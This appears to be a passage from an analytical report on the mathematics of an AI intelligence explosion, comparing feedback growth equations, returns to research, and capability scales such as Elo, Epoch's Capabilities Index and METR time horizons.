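In mathematical terms, a process without feedback follows some curve y = F(t). Closing the loop replaces time with the accumulated product, giving

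dy/dt = F(y)

If the original curve was the straight line y = At, the new equation is dy/dt = Ay, and growth becomes exponential.

His main example is a chip company. In the ordinary world, researchers think at a constant speed, and the speed of computers rises as e^t. Suppose that the researchers, their factories' robots and everyone else in the economy ran as software on the chips they were producing. Computer speed would then depend on how long the researchers had spent *thinking*, which Yudkowsky labels y. Since y accumulates at whatever speed the chips run,

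dy/dt = e^y

and y reaches infinity at a finite date. As in Jordan's thought experiment about copied minds, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, had published a similar toy model in 1985, as Forethought recounts.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it involves faster minds but not smarter ones. He uses it to distinguish two situations that look alike: "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." He guessed that if Intel's engineers could use chips from ten years in the future, the 18-month doubling time would change by about a month. If the researchers themselves ran on computers, chips from six doublings ahead would speed up their whole civilisation 64 times.

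A commenter who had worked at Intel disputed the guess about Intel. He thought that computing power from ten years ahead would let engineers finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster, because so much of the work was simulation. But he assumed, conservatively, that it would not improve the manufacturing process, which sets the number of transistors on a chip. If he is right, more computing power would greatly speed up design but might not help manufacturing, so the test has no single result for the whole industry.

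The economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that loops in which several growth factors reinforce one another needn't produce accelerating growth, and that the model left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most loops wouldn't take off. The substitution is sound for the chip company because its research curve depends on thinking time. For other curves, someone has to show that the accumulated product can replace time.

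### Sublinear returns and the keyhole

In the comments, Yudkowsky also mentioned applying the substitution to a logarithmic research curve, which turns y = log t into dy/dt = log y. This is the T log T equation again. He remarked that with sublinear returns, where the curve F rises more slowly than a straight line, the recursive version would be slower than the original.

By his own rule, that's usually wrong. Once F(y) exceeds 1, y gains more than one unit for each unit of time, so it rises faster than t. A sublinear F(t) rises more slowly than t in the long run, so the recursive version must eventually overtake it. For the square root, the original curve is √t and the recursive one, started from just above zero, is about t²/4. The recursive curve moves ahead after about 2.5 units of time and stays ahead.

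A version of the chip company example shows how much feedback helps in the logarithmic case. Suppose that chips start at human thinking speed, and that after y years of research their speed is 1 + ln(1 + y) times the human rate. After a century of work, human researchers would have chips 5.6 times as fast as the original ones. Researchers running on the chips would do about 620 years of thinking in the same century, and their chips would end up about 7.4 times as fast as the original ones. Recursion still helps, but the extra five centuries of thought make the final chips only about a third faster.

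Yudkowsky's remark does hold in one edge case. If dy/dt = log y and a system starts at exactly y = 1, its growth rate is zero and it stays there forever. He also observed that a loop can stall for a very long time if its current output is flat, and gave this as the reason that a compiler which optimises its own code doesn't explode. It speeds itself up once and then finds no further improvements. A flat stretch matters less for a system that is already fast. If chips made no progress during ten years of thinking, researchers running 64 times faster than people would do that thinking in about eight weeks.

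Yudkowsky argued that when a complicated chain of equations feeds back into itself, it should either level off or grow explosively. In his view, a soft takeoff, meaning a gradual rise that people can keep up with, would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this possibility an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

The equation dA/dt = kA^p does not have a narrow keyhole. For every value of p between 0 and 1, A grows in the long run as a power of time, T^(1/(1−p)). It never flattens out and never becomes infinite. Suppose that A starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 100% a year, compounding continuously:

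| Feedback exponent (p) | Value of A after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite |

Growth is even more gradual when p is below 0.5, which is half of the range between 0 and 1. Exactly exponential growth requires p to equal exactly 1. If that's what Yudkowsky meant by a soft takeoff, the range of conditions that would produce one is narrow, but growth can be gradual without being exponential.

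One could defend him by counting slow polynomial growth as a fizzle. At p = 0.5, the growth rate falls from 100% a year to about 2% after a century, which is ordinary for a modern economy. Even so, A is by then 2,601 times as large as at the start. The table also shows what may have prompted the claim, since changing p from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a thousandfold rise into an infinite one. Near p = 1, small errors about the strength of the feedback change the forecast enormously, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including predictions of an explosion.

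The commenter who had cited Rescher also challenged Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, writing that the intuition was convincing only if the process contained no negative feedback, which seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of such feedback other than diminishing returns, and wondered why an AI wouldn't simply remove it. He thought history had already nearly ruled out diminishing returns of the required kind. But any p between 0 and 1 produces the middle ground, without a special braking mechanism or a finely tuned law, and human history is weak evidence about p for a feedback loop that has not yet closed.

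### The condition for singular growth

Powers of A are only one family of feedback rules, and a logarithmic curve easily leads outside it. Forethought gives a test that covers any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A), provided that f(A) stays positive as A rises. To gain a small amount dA, the system needs a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total duration of the climb:

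t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, its value is the time at which A reaches infinity, and growth is singular. If it diverges, A stays finite at every date. Forethought calls convergence the blow-up condition.

For f(A) = A^p, the integral converges only when p is above 1, the familiar threshold. For f(A) = log A it diverges, so the CITP equation can't produce a singularity. It also diverges for f(A) = A log A, though very slowly. But it converges for f(A) = A(log A)², and for every f(A) = A(log A)^q with q above 1. A process can therefore reach a singularity even when f(A) grows more slowly than every power of A above the first. These equations assume that the feedback loop can run arbitrarily fast, and a minimum generation time would rule out a true singularity.

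The next table applies the test to the feedback rules for a system on a logarithmic curve, where C = a ln R. The first row, which has no feedback, is the baseline.

| How resources grow | Resources over time | Capability over time | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed percentage rate, whatever C is | Exponential | Linear | No |
| dR/dt proportional to C | About T log T | About log T | No |
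| dR/dt proportional to e^(bC), with ab between 0 and 1 | A power of T | About log T | No |
| dR/dt proportional to e^(bC), with ab = 1 | Exponential | Linear | No |
| dR/dt proportional to CR | Double exponential | Exponential | No |
| dR/dt proportional to e^(bC), with ab above 1 | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at the same date | Yes |

In the last row, capability becomes infinite when resources do, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The blow-up condition therefore gives the same result whether a researcher measures a quantity or its logarithm.

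Whether growth is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite in finite time, is a separate question from whether it is fast. If dA/dt = A log A, with time in years, natural logarithms and a starting value of about 2.7, growth is not singular, but A passes 10^100 in less than five and a half years. If dA/dt = 0.02A^1.01, starting from 1, growth begins at 2% a year and becomes infinite after 5,000 years, so it is far less of a concern for the next decade than the first case.

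The condition also limits what measurements can establish, because convergence depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels of A, and a fast stretch further up can outweigh a slow one lower down. Forethought therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth. An exponent of 1.2 over the last few doublings could be followed by one of 0.8 over the next few, and the system would then slow down after what had looked like the start of an explosion.

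## The argument that ideas get harder to find

A self-improving system might face diminishing returns even if its capability kept pace with its resources, because the problems that remain in any field tend to be the hard ones. Thorstad gives this as a separate reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Economists have expressed the same idea as an equation, which also shows how an explosion could happen anyway.

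### Thorstad's case

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this would require growth to accelerate and stay fast over a huge range. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two defenders of the hypothesis, take 100 to 1,000 times the human level as their minimum. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

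Thorstad uses world population to illustrate the difficulty. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even a long period of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

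Thorstad expects AI progress to flatten partly because research productivity, the output from a fixed amount of research, usually falls as a field matures. He cites drug development, agriculture and computer chips as examples. He expects better researchers to face the same shortage of easy discoveries, which Aghion and colleagues compare to a fished-out pond. He adds that even a small decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

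He uses this argument against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every 10% improvement in the designer makes the next system at least 10% better, the steps never shrink, and an explosion follows as long as each step is quick enough. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

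Thorstad points out that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. They remove an argument for an explosion but don't show that one won't happen, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do. He thinks the hypothesis is extraordinary enough that its defenders should provide strong evidence, and that they haven't.

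There is also a gap between Thorstad's premise and his conclusion. He says that falling productivity concerns what a fixed research input achieves, not how much input AI systems supply, and in a self-improving system the input isn't fixed. He notes that several arguments for an explosion already build falling productivity into their models. He counts this as a concession, but it also means that the premise doesn't rule out an explosion in those models.

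Bostrom's account of self-improvement makes the gap easier to see:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Thorstad argues that recalcitrance will rise. But if AI systems do the designing, optimisation power also rises, and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

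### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that allows an exact comparison:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 52% if λ = 0.6.

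The exponent β covers the difficulty of finding ideas. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, because each 10% improvement takes more work than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

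"Harder to find" here refers to percentage improvements. The next *unit* of A takes more work than the last only if β is above 1. When β is between 0 and 1, a fixed group of researchers adds more units each year than the year before, but the percentage increase in A shrinks.

A fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth under this equation, because A then rises only as t^(1/β). According to Forethought, Jones explains past exponential growth by saying that better technology supported an exponentially growing population. The percentage growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of researchers then goes with λ/β doublings of technology, and λ/β is the returns ratio, r.

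Falling research productivity therefore can't settle the matter. If the number of researchers doubles while technology keeps growing by the same percentage each year, growth per researcher halves, whether r is 0.5 or 5. To work out r, one also needs to know how many times the technology doubled in the meantime. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014. That corresponds to only about four doublings of research effort, while chip technology doubled many more times.

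### What happens when AI does the research

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research, as well as people could, on a fixed stock of chips. Let A stand for their computational efficiency, the amount of research they can do with a given amount of computing power, C. The research workforce is then

L = C × A

If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

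dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant. This leaves the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is singular when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. The λ in the exponent comes from the growing workforce, and the −β comes from ideas getting harder to find.

Toby Ord's Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses r for the exponent that this report calls p. This report's p and r pass 1 together, because p − 1 = β(r − 1), but they generally differ otherwise.

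The result extends beyond AI research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that models of the whole economy built on the same theory of ideas generally produce explosive growth once reinvested output can increase the supply of labour. The human population grows slowly however rich an economy becomes, but a more efficient AI system can multiply its own workforce.

### Two cases with diminishing returns

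In both of the following cases, researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find. Only β differs.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio (r) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Feedback exponent (p) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Long-run growth with a fixed number of researchers | t^2.5 | t^1.25 |
| Long-run growth when AI does the research | Singular | t^5 |
| Years taken by the first four doublings, if the first takes one year | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 |
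| Years for A to rise about a thousandfold | 5.8 | 20 |
| Years for A to rise about a millionfold | 7.2 | 101 |

In the first case, A becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. In the second, it grows forever, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Both cases have diminishing returns, so their presence alone doesn't determine whether growth explodes or gradually slows.

The first case also shows that the growth rate can rise despite the compounding decline Thorstad describes. After ten doublings of A, a given amount of research effort produces only a sixteenth of the percentage growth it did at the start. But there are now 1,024 times as many AI researchers, who together work 64 times as fast even after allowing for duplication, so the percentage growth rate has quadrupled. In the second case, ideas have become 256 times harder to find, which outweighs the same 64-fold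 gain, and the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its original level.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists the growing difficulty of finding ideas and duplicated effort as frictions that the feedback loop could overcome, although it describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

Thorstad's demand for *sustained* growth holds up better than his point about compounding. The calculations above assume that λ and β stay constant, which they may not. Suppose that β starts at 0.4, as in the first case, but rises by 0.05 with every doubling of A. Growth then accelerates for four doublings, until β reaches λ. By then A has risen only sixteenfold, and progress keeps slowing afterward, so the initial ratio of 1.5 would have been a poor predictor of later growth.

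Ord also points out that when the equation's exponents are constant, diminishing returns can slow the growth of A but never stop it. He regards this as a by-product of the simple power law, since more flexible equations can easily level off at a ceiling. A sceptic could therefore accept everything in the table and still expect progress to stop. But to rule out an explosion on these grounds, the sceptic would have to argue that the ceiling is low or that β rises quickly, which is a stronger claim than that ideas get harder to find.

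### Where the two claims meet

Jones's equation also explains why it's so easy to confuse diminishing returns to research with a logarithmic curve. Take the simplest case, λ = 1, in which researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Let E be cumulative effort, the total amount of research that anyone has done so far. Rearranging the equation and adding up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδE

where A₀ is the starting level. Once E is large, the starting level hardly matters, and A rises in proportion to E^(1/β). Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, taking logarithms gives

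log A ≈ r log E + constant

Efficiency follows a power law in effort, so its logarithm follows a logarithmic curve. Each doubling of cumulative effort adds r doublings of A, where r, the returns ratio, is the slope of that curve. When λ is below 1, Tadepalli's version of the formula replaces E with cumulative research net of duplication. If the research workforce grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative effort still adds r doublings of A in the long run.

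The same research record can therefore show increasing or diminishing returns, depending on what one counts:

| Cumulative effort (E) | A, if r = 1.5 | Doublings of A, if r = 1.5 | A, if r = 0.75 | Doublings of A, if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.25 |

The number of doublings of A follows a logarithmic curve whether r is 1.5 or 0.75. Measured in units of A, returns increase when r is 1.5 and diminish when r is 0.75. With λ = 1, diminishing returns in units of A rule out singular growth in this model. Diminishing returns in doublings occur at every value of r, so they don't rule it out. The usual evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is falling percentage growth per researcher, which is evidence of diminishing returns in doublings.

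*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out, on behalf of sceptics, an argument that mixes up the two claims. The premises are that most tasks need exponentially more computing power for linear gains and that easy discoveries soon run out. The conclusion is that an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets a return of log(w), that reinvesting the gain produces log(w + log(w)), and that the sequence quickly converges.

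With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, for example, the first return is about 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later ones barely change. But the argument adds the return to w as though both were in the same units, so 1,000 units of work yield about seven more. If the return instead counted doublings of efficiency, 1,000 units of work at r = 1 would yield about ten doublings, and the next round would begin with roughly a thousand times the capacity. The logarithm alone doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

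### The condition in terms of doublings

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the condition without an equation in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software needs less than twice as much research as the last, so a workforce that has doubled finishes it sooner. Each doubling takes longer if r is below 1, because it needs more than twice as much research.

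They illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI researcher finishes it in two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, later ones are faster still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In both examples, each doubling needs more papers than the last. In the long run, the first example corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the second to about 1.7.

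A fizzle can be fast at first. If software doubles in one month when full automation arrives and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly to the yearly progress of leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including hardware growth, and find the two similar. Such growth would not be super-exponential, but it could still count as an explosion if the word only means fast growth.

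They expect a power law for a reason similar to Cotton-Barratt's account of experience curves, in which logarithmic returns combine with improvements that multiply. They expect logarithmic returns where a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that most of the support for this is indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their whole analysis.

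They also accept that r must eventually fall to zero, since physics presumably limits what software can do on fixed hardware. But they see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the first systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans are probably just the first life on Earth intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent life possible. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes a low limit, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall on the way to a high one.

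### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord objects that this kind of model doesn't describe an *intelligence* explosion. In the equation L = C × A, a higher A means the same chips can run more AI researchers, but no individual researcher gets smarter. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. Defining A this way leaves intelligence out of the model, which avoids the difficult question of how to measure it.

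He thinks the model may still be useful as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent as well as more efficient, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. But he warns that even unlimited efficiency need not produce a system that surpasses humans at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off on other tasks.

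Eth and Davidson try to include intelligence by converting it into efficiency. They count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the total cognitive output of AI as much as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the mathematics intact, but it assumes that enough ordinary researchers can always match a better one. Tadepalli finds that implausible for AI research. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

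Tadepalli therefore treats efficiency and capability separately. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks per unit of computing power. Each has its own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both ratios to be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, a workforce that isn't growing fast enough has to cover more and more tasks.

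How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, the low end of the growth models Tadepalli cites, if half the tasks still needed people, research could never exceed four times what the human researchers would achieve alone, however efficiently AI did the rest. If only a tenth of the tasks needed people, the limit would be 100 times. In his model, an explosion is possible even if AI never takes over the last task, provided the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

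This weakens Ord's suggestion that the efficiency model is a lower bound. It may be one if AI can already do every research task as well as people can, as L = C × A assumes. If AI can't, the model may predict an explosion where none would occur. Tadepalli's own model doesn't completely remove the problem of intelligence either, because it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so doing a task brilliantly counts the same as doing it adequately with fewer resources.

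## Whether the logarithm belongs to the system or to the scale

A growth model that includes intelligence itself needs a capability scale, which is a rule for assigning numbers to systems of different ability. The same systems can follow a logarithmic curve on one scale and a power law on another, so a logarithm in the results may describe the systems or only the way people score them.

### Chess programs on four scales

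Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Leaving draws aside, the chance that player A beats player B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

where E is a player's rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Ord explains in his Forethought paper that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, gives each player a strength S, and the odds that one player beats another are simply the ratio of their strengths. Apart from an arbitrary constant,

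E = 400 log₁₀ S

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power, R, went with 242 more Elo points in chess. Substituting this into the equation gives

S = cR^0.605

where 0.605 is 242/400. Chess programs therefore follow a logarithmic curve in Elo points and a power law in strength. Each doubling of computing power adds about 73 points, which is the same thing as multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The exponent for Go is almost identical, at 0.615.

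The next table extends this relation over three tenfold increases, again ignoring draws. Its last column gives the odds that the improved program wins both games of a two-game match rather than losing both.

| Computing power | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original program | Chance of beating it | Odds of winning both games rather than losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
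| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% | 16 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% | 263 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% | about 4,270 |

The columns describe the same programs playing the same games, but they show a logarithmic curve, a power law with diminishing returns, a saturating curve and a power law with *increasing* returns.

The conversion also explains why the log-log slope of 0.05 that Thompson and colleagues reported for chess is so much lower than 0.605. They calculated the slope from the Elo score itself, and Elo has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave Elo's predictions unchanged, but it would lower the slope from 0.05 to about 0.03 for a program rated 2,100.

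### The dispute over Go ranks

Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection in 2010 to rwallace's use of Elo. One compared ratings to loudness, since a sound with ten times the energy seems only a bit louder. The commenter argued that a unit that already compensates for huge leaps in power makes those leaps easy to overlook.

rwallace had also cited Go ranks, which run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. A commenter argued that these ranks conceal a similar effect, because going from 9 kyu to 8 kyu is easy and going from 8 dan to 9 dan is very difficult. Perplexed replied that one could turn the argument around. A 5-kyu player can give a 9-kyu player a four-stone handicap, meaning four extra stones on the board at the start, and still have a good chance of winning. A 9-dan player who gave a 5-dan player four stones would be crushed. Measured in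 stones, the top ranks are closer together than the lower ones.

Part of this disagreement came from mixing two ranking systems. Amateur ranks are meant to be one handicap stone apart, while professional dan ranks are closer together. But Perplexed had also asked whether skill should be measured by the odds of winning, the logarithm of those odds, the handicap in stones that would make a game even, or the compensation in points that would do the same. Nobody in the thread gave a good reason for choosing one.

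Strength is in one respect a more natural unit than Elo. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and that doubling it doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. But the odds of winning may not be what people mean by being good at chess. The best engines would never lose to a human in thousands of games, largely because humans make clear mistakes and engines don't, yet few people would conclude that the engines are thousands of times better at chess. Evenly matched engines also draw so often that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions, and it's debatable whether playing those positions well is the same skill.

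### Altman's logarithm

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly data and computing power. He also wrote that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

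Altman uses "super-exponential" to describe value as a function of intelligence, not of time. Each extra point of intelligence would raise value by a larger percentage than the last. If each point raised value by the same percentage, value would follow a power law in resources. Taken literally, his claim implies that value would eventually rise faster than any power of resources, and doubling the spending would then more than double the value. Altman thus uses the logarithmic curve that sceptics cite against an explosion as part of an argument for spending much more.

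He supports the logarithm with scaling laws, which he describes as accurate over many orders of magnitude. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the resources used to train it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss and finds that accuracy rises as the 1/20th power of compute. On that scale the scaling law is a very shallow power law, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute.

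A power law this shallow is hard to tell from a logarithm except over a very long range. Starting from an accuracy of 1, the first tenfold increase in computing adds 0.12 and the third adds 0.15. After 20 tenfold increases, accuracy reaches 10 under the power law, while a logarithmic curve with the same first step reaches about 3.4. "Roughly the log" may be a fair description of the range that anyone has observed, if accuracy is a good measure of intelligence, which the scaling laws can't establish.

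Altman gives no data for the claim about value, though his conclusion about investment depends mainly on it. He does report that the price per token, or small piece of text, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but this doesn't measure what a higher level of intelligence would be worth. He also asks readers to imagine a million AI agents, each comparable to a fairly junior software engineer. That example illustrates the value of having many copies of one system, which is different from the value of a more intelligent one.

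### The defence from intelligence testing

One defender of the logarithmic scale on LessWrong argues that it is the natural one, citing benchmarks and IQ tests. Benchmark scores tend to follow a symmetrical S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Most benchmarks go from low scores to high ones as effective compute grows by a factor of between about 3 and 100. Without the logarithm, the curves would be lopsided and their widths would grow roughly in proportion to the compute involved, so the logarithm gives a simpler description.

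Psychologists use a similar curve in item response theory, the statistical theory behind many modern tests. It models a person's chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped function of the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The defender roughly estimates that the chance on a typical question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Scores on a typical benchmark cover the same range over one tenfold increase in effective compute, so the defender equates that increase with 50 IQ points. At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, far more than straightforward scaling is likely to provide.

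A reader replied that the curves have this shape by design. Nobody releases a benchmark that existing models have already mastered, scores can't rise above 100%, and designers make benchmarks hard enough to last a while, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. The defender answered that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on the logarithmic scale, which is a reasonable reply if the pattern holds up. Another reader objected that training loss follows a power law, and that some research finds performance on tasks to be linear in how well a model compresses text. The defender responded that most curves look straight over a short enough range.

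The analogy has a more basic limitation, because the S-shaped curve yields a power law as easily as a logarithm. When the chance of success on a given task rises from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If that takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, the odds rise as effective compute to the power of 1.9, so by that measure returns are increasing. For a benchmark that takes two tenfold increases, the exponent is about 0.95.

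Test theory can sometimes justify the spacing of a scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, discusses the special status of the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. In the Rasch model, an equal step in ability adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds on every question, as an equal step in Elo does against every opponent. But the model makes exactly the same predictions if each ability X is replaced with e^X and differences are replaced with ratios, so the theory doesn't favour the logarithmic scale over the exponential one.

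The comparison with IQ also puts people and AI systems on one axis, which *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models. The defender doesn't treat equal steps as small, and thinks a system 100 IQ points ahead of its opponents could reliably beat them if it could choose where to compete. In that view, only the difference in IQ would matter, not the ratio.

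### What a straight line on the capability index shows

The most developed scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one number and estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them. This lets people compare models over periods long enough for any single benchmark to become too easy.

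The underlying equation is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model exactly level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI then sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

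A gap of a few index points can mean a large difference in score on one benchmark and very little on another. In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano has an index value of about 139 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, at about 142, scores 19%. Their scores would barely differ on a benchmark that both models had nearly mastered.

If the index C rises in a straight line over time, the model implies that the ratio of right to wrong answers on any fixed benchmark grows exponentially, because equal steps in C multiply that ratio by equal factors. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line if the vertical axis shows C and as an exponential curve if it shows e^C.

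Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of a trend in its Capabilities Index has no meaning, but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. In theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in the index. When the index launched, for example, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete.

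*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the claim about changes in slope. The equation assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted or stretched. Other shapes can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. The essay concedes that using another shape would change the fine details more than the broad trend.

The essay raises a more serious concern, which is that benchmarks change along with the models. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning were released at about the same time. The essay calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones. The faster trend could therefore come partly from testing models on what they had just become good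 at. This evidence is far from conclusive, as the essay admits, but it still makes a bend in the line weaker evidence of accelerating capability than it looks.

### What a straight line on the time-horizon chart shows

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It times people on a set of mostly software-related tasks, then tests whether AI models can complete the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate for the model.

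As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains, the equation has almost the same form as Epoch AI's. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

The logarithm of the horizon represents capability, and the logarithm of task length represents difficulty. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line on the chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

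According to the essay, the logarithm of the horizon is close to linear in the percentage of tasks a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six more percentage points. By its figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to roughly eight more percentage points.

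Few people would call that update a bigger advance than everything before it, so minutes are probably a poor scale for overall capability. The essay suggests that the exponential growth comes from the human times used to measure tasks, which may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for people. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential gains in the horizon. Task lengths also depend on whom METR times. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If timing only people like its own engineers had made every task ten times shorter, all the horizons would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

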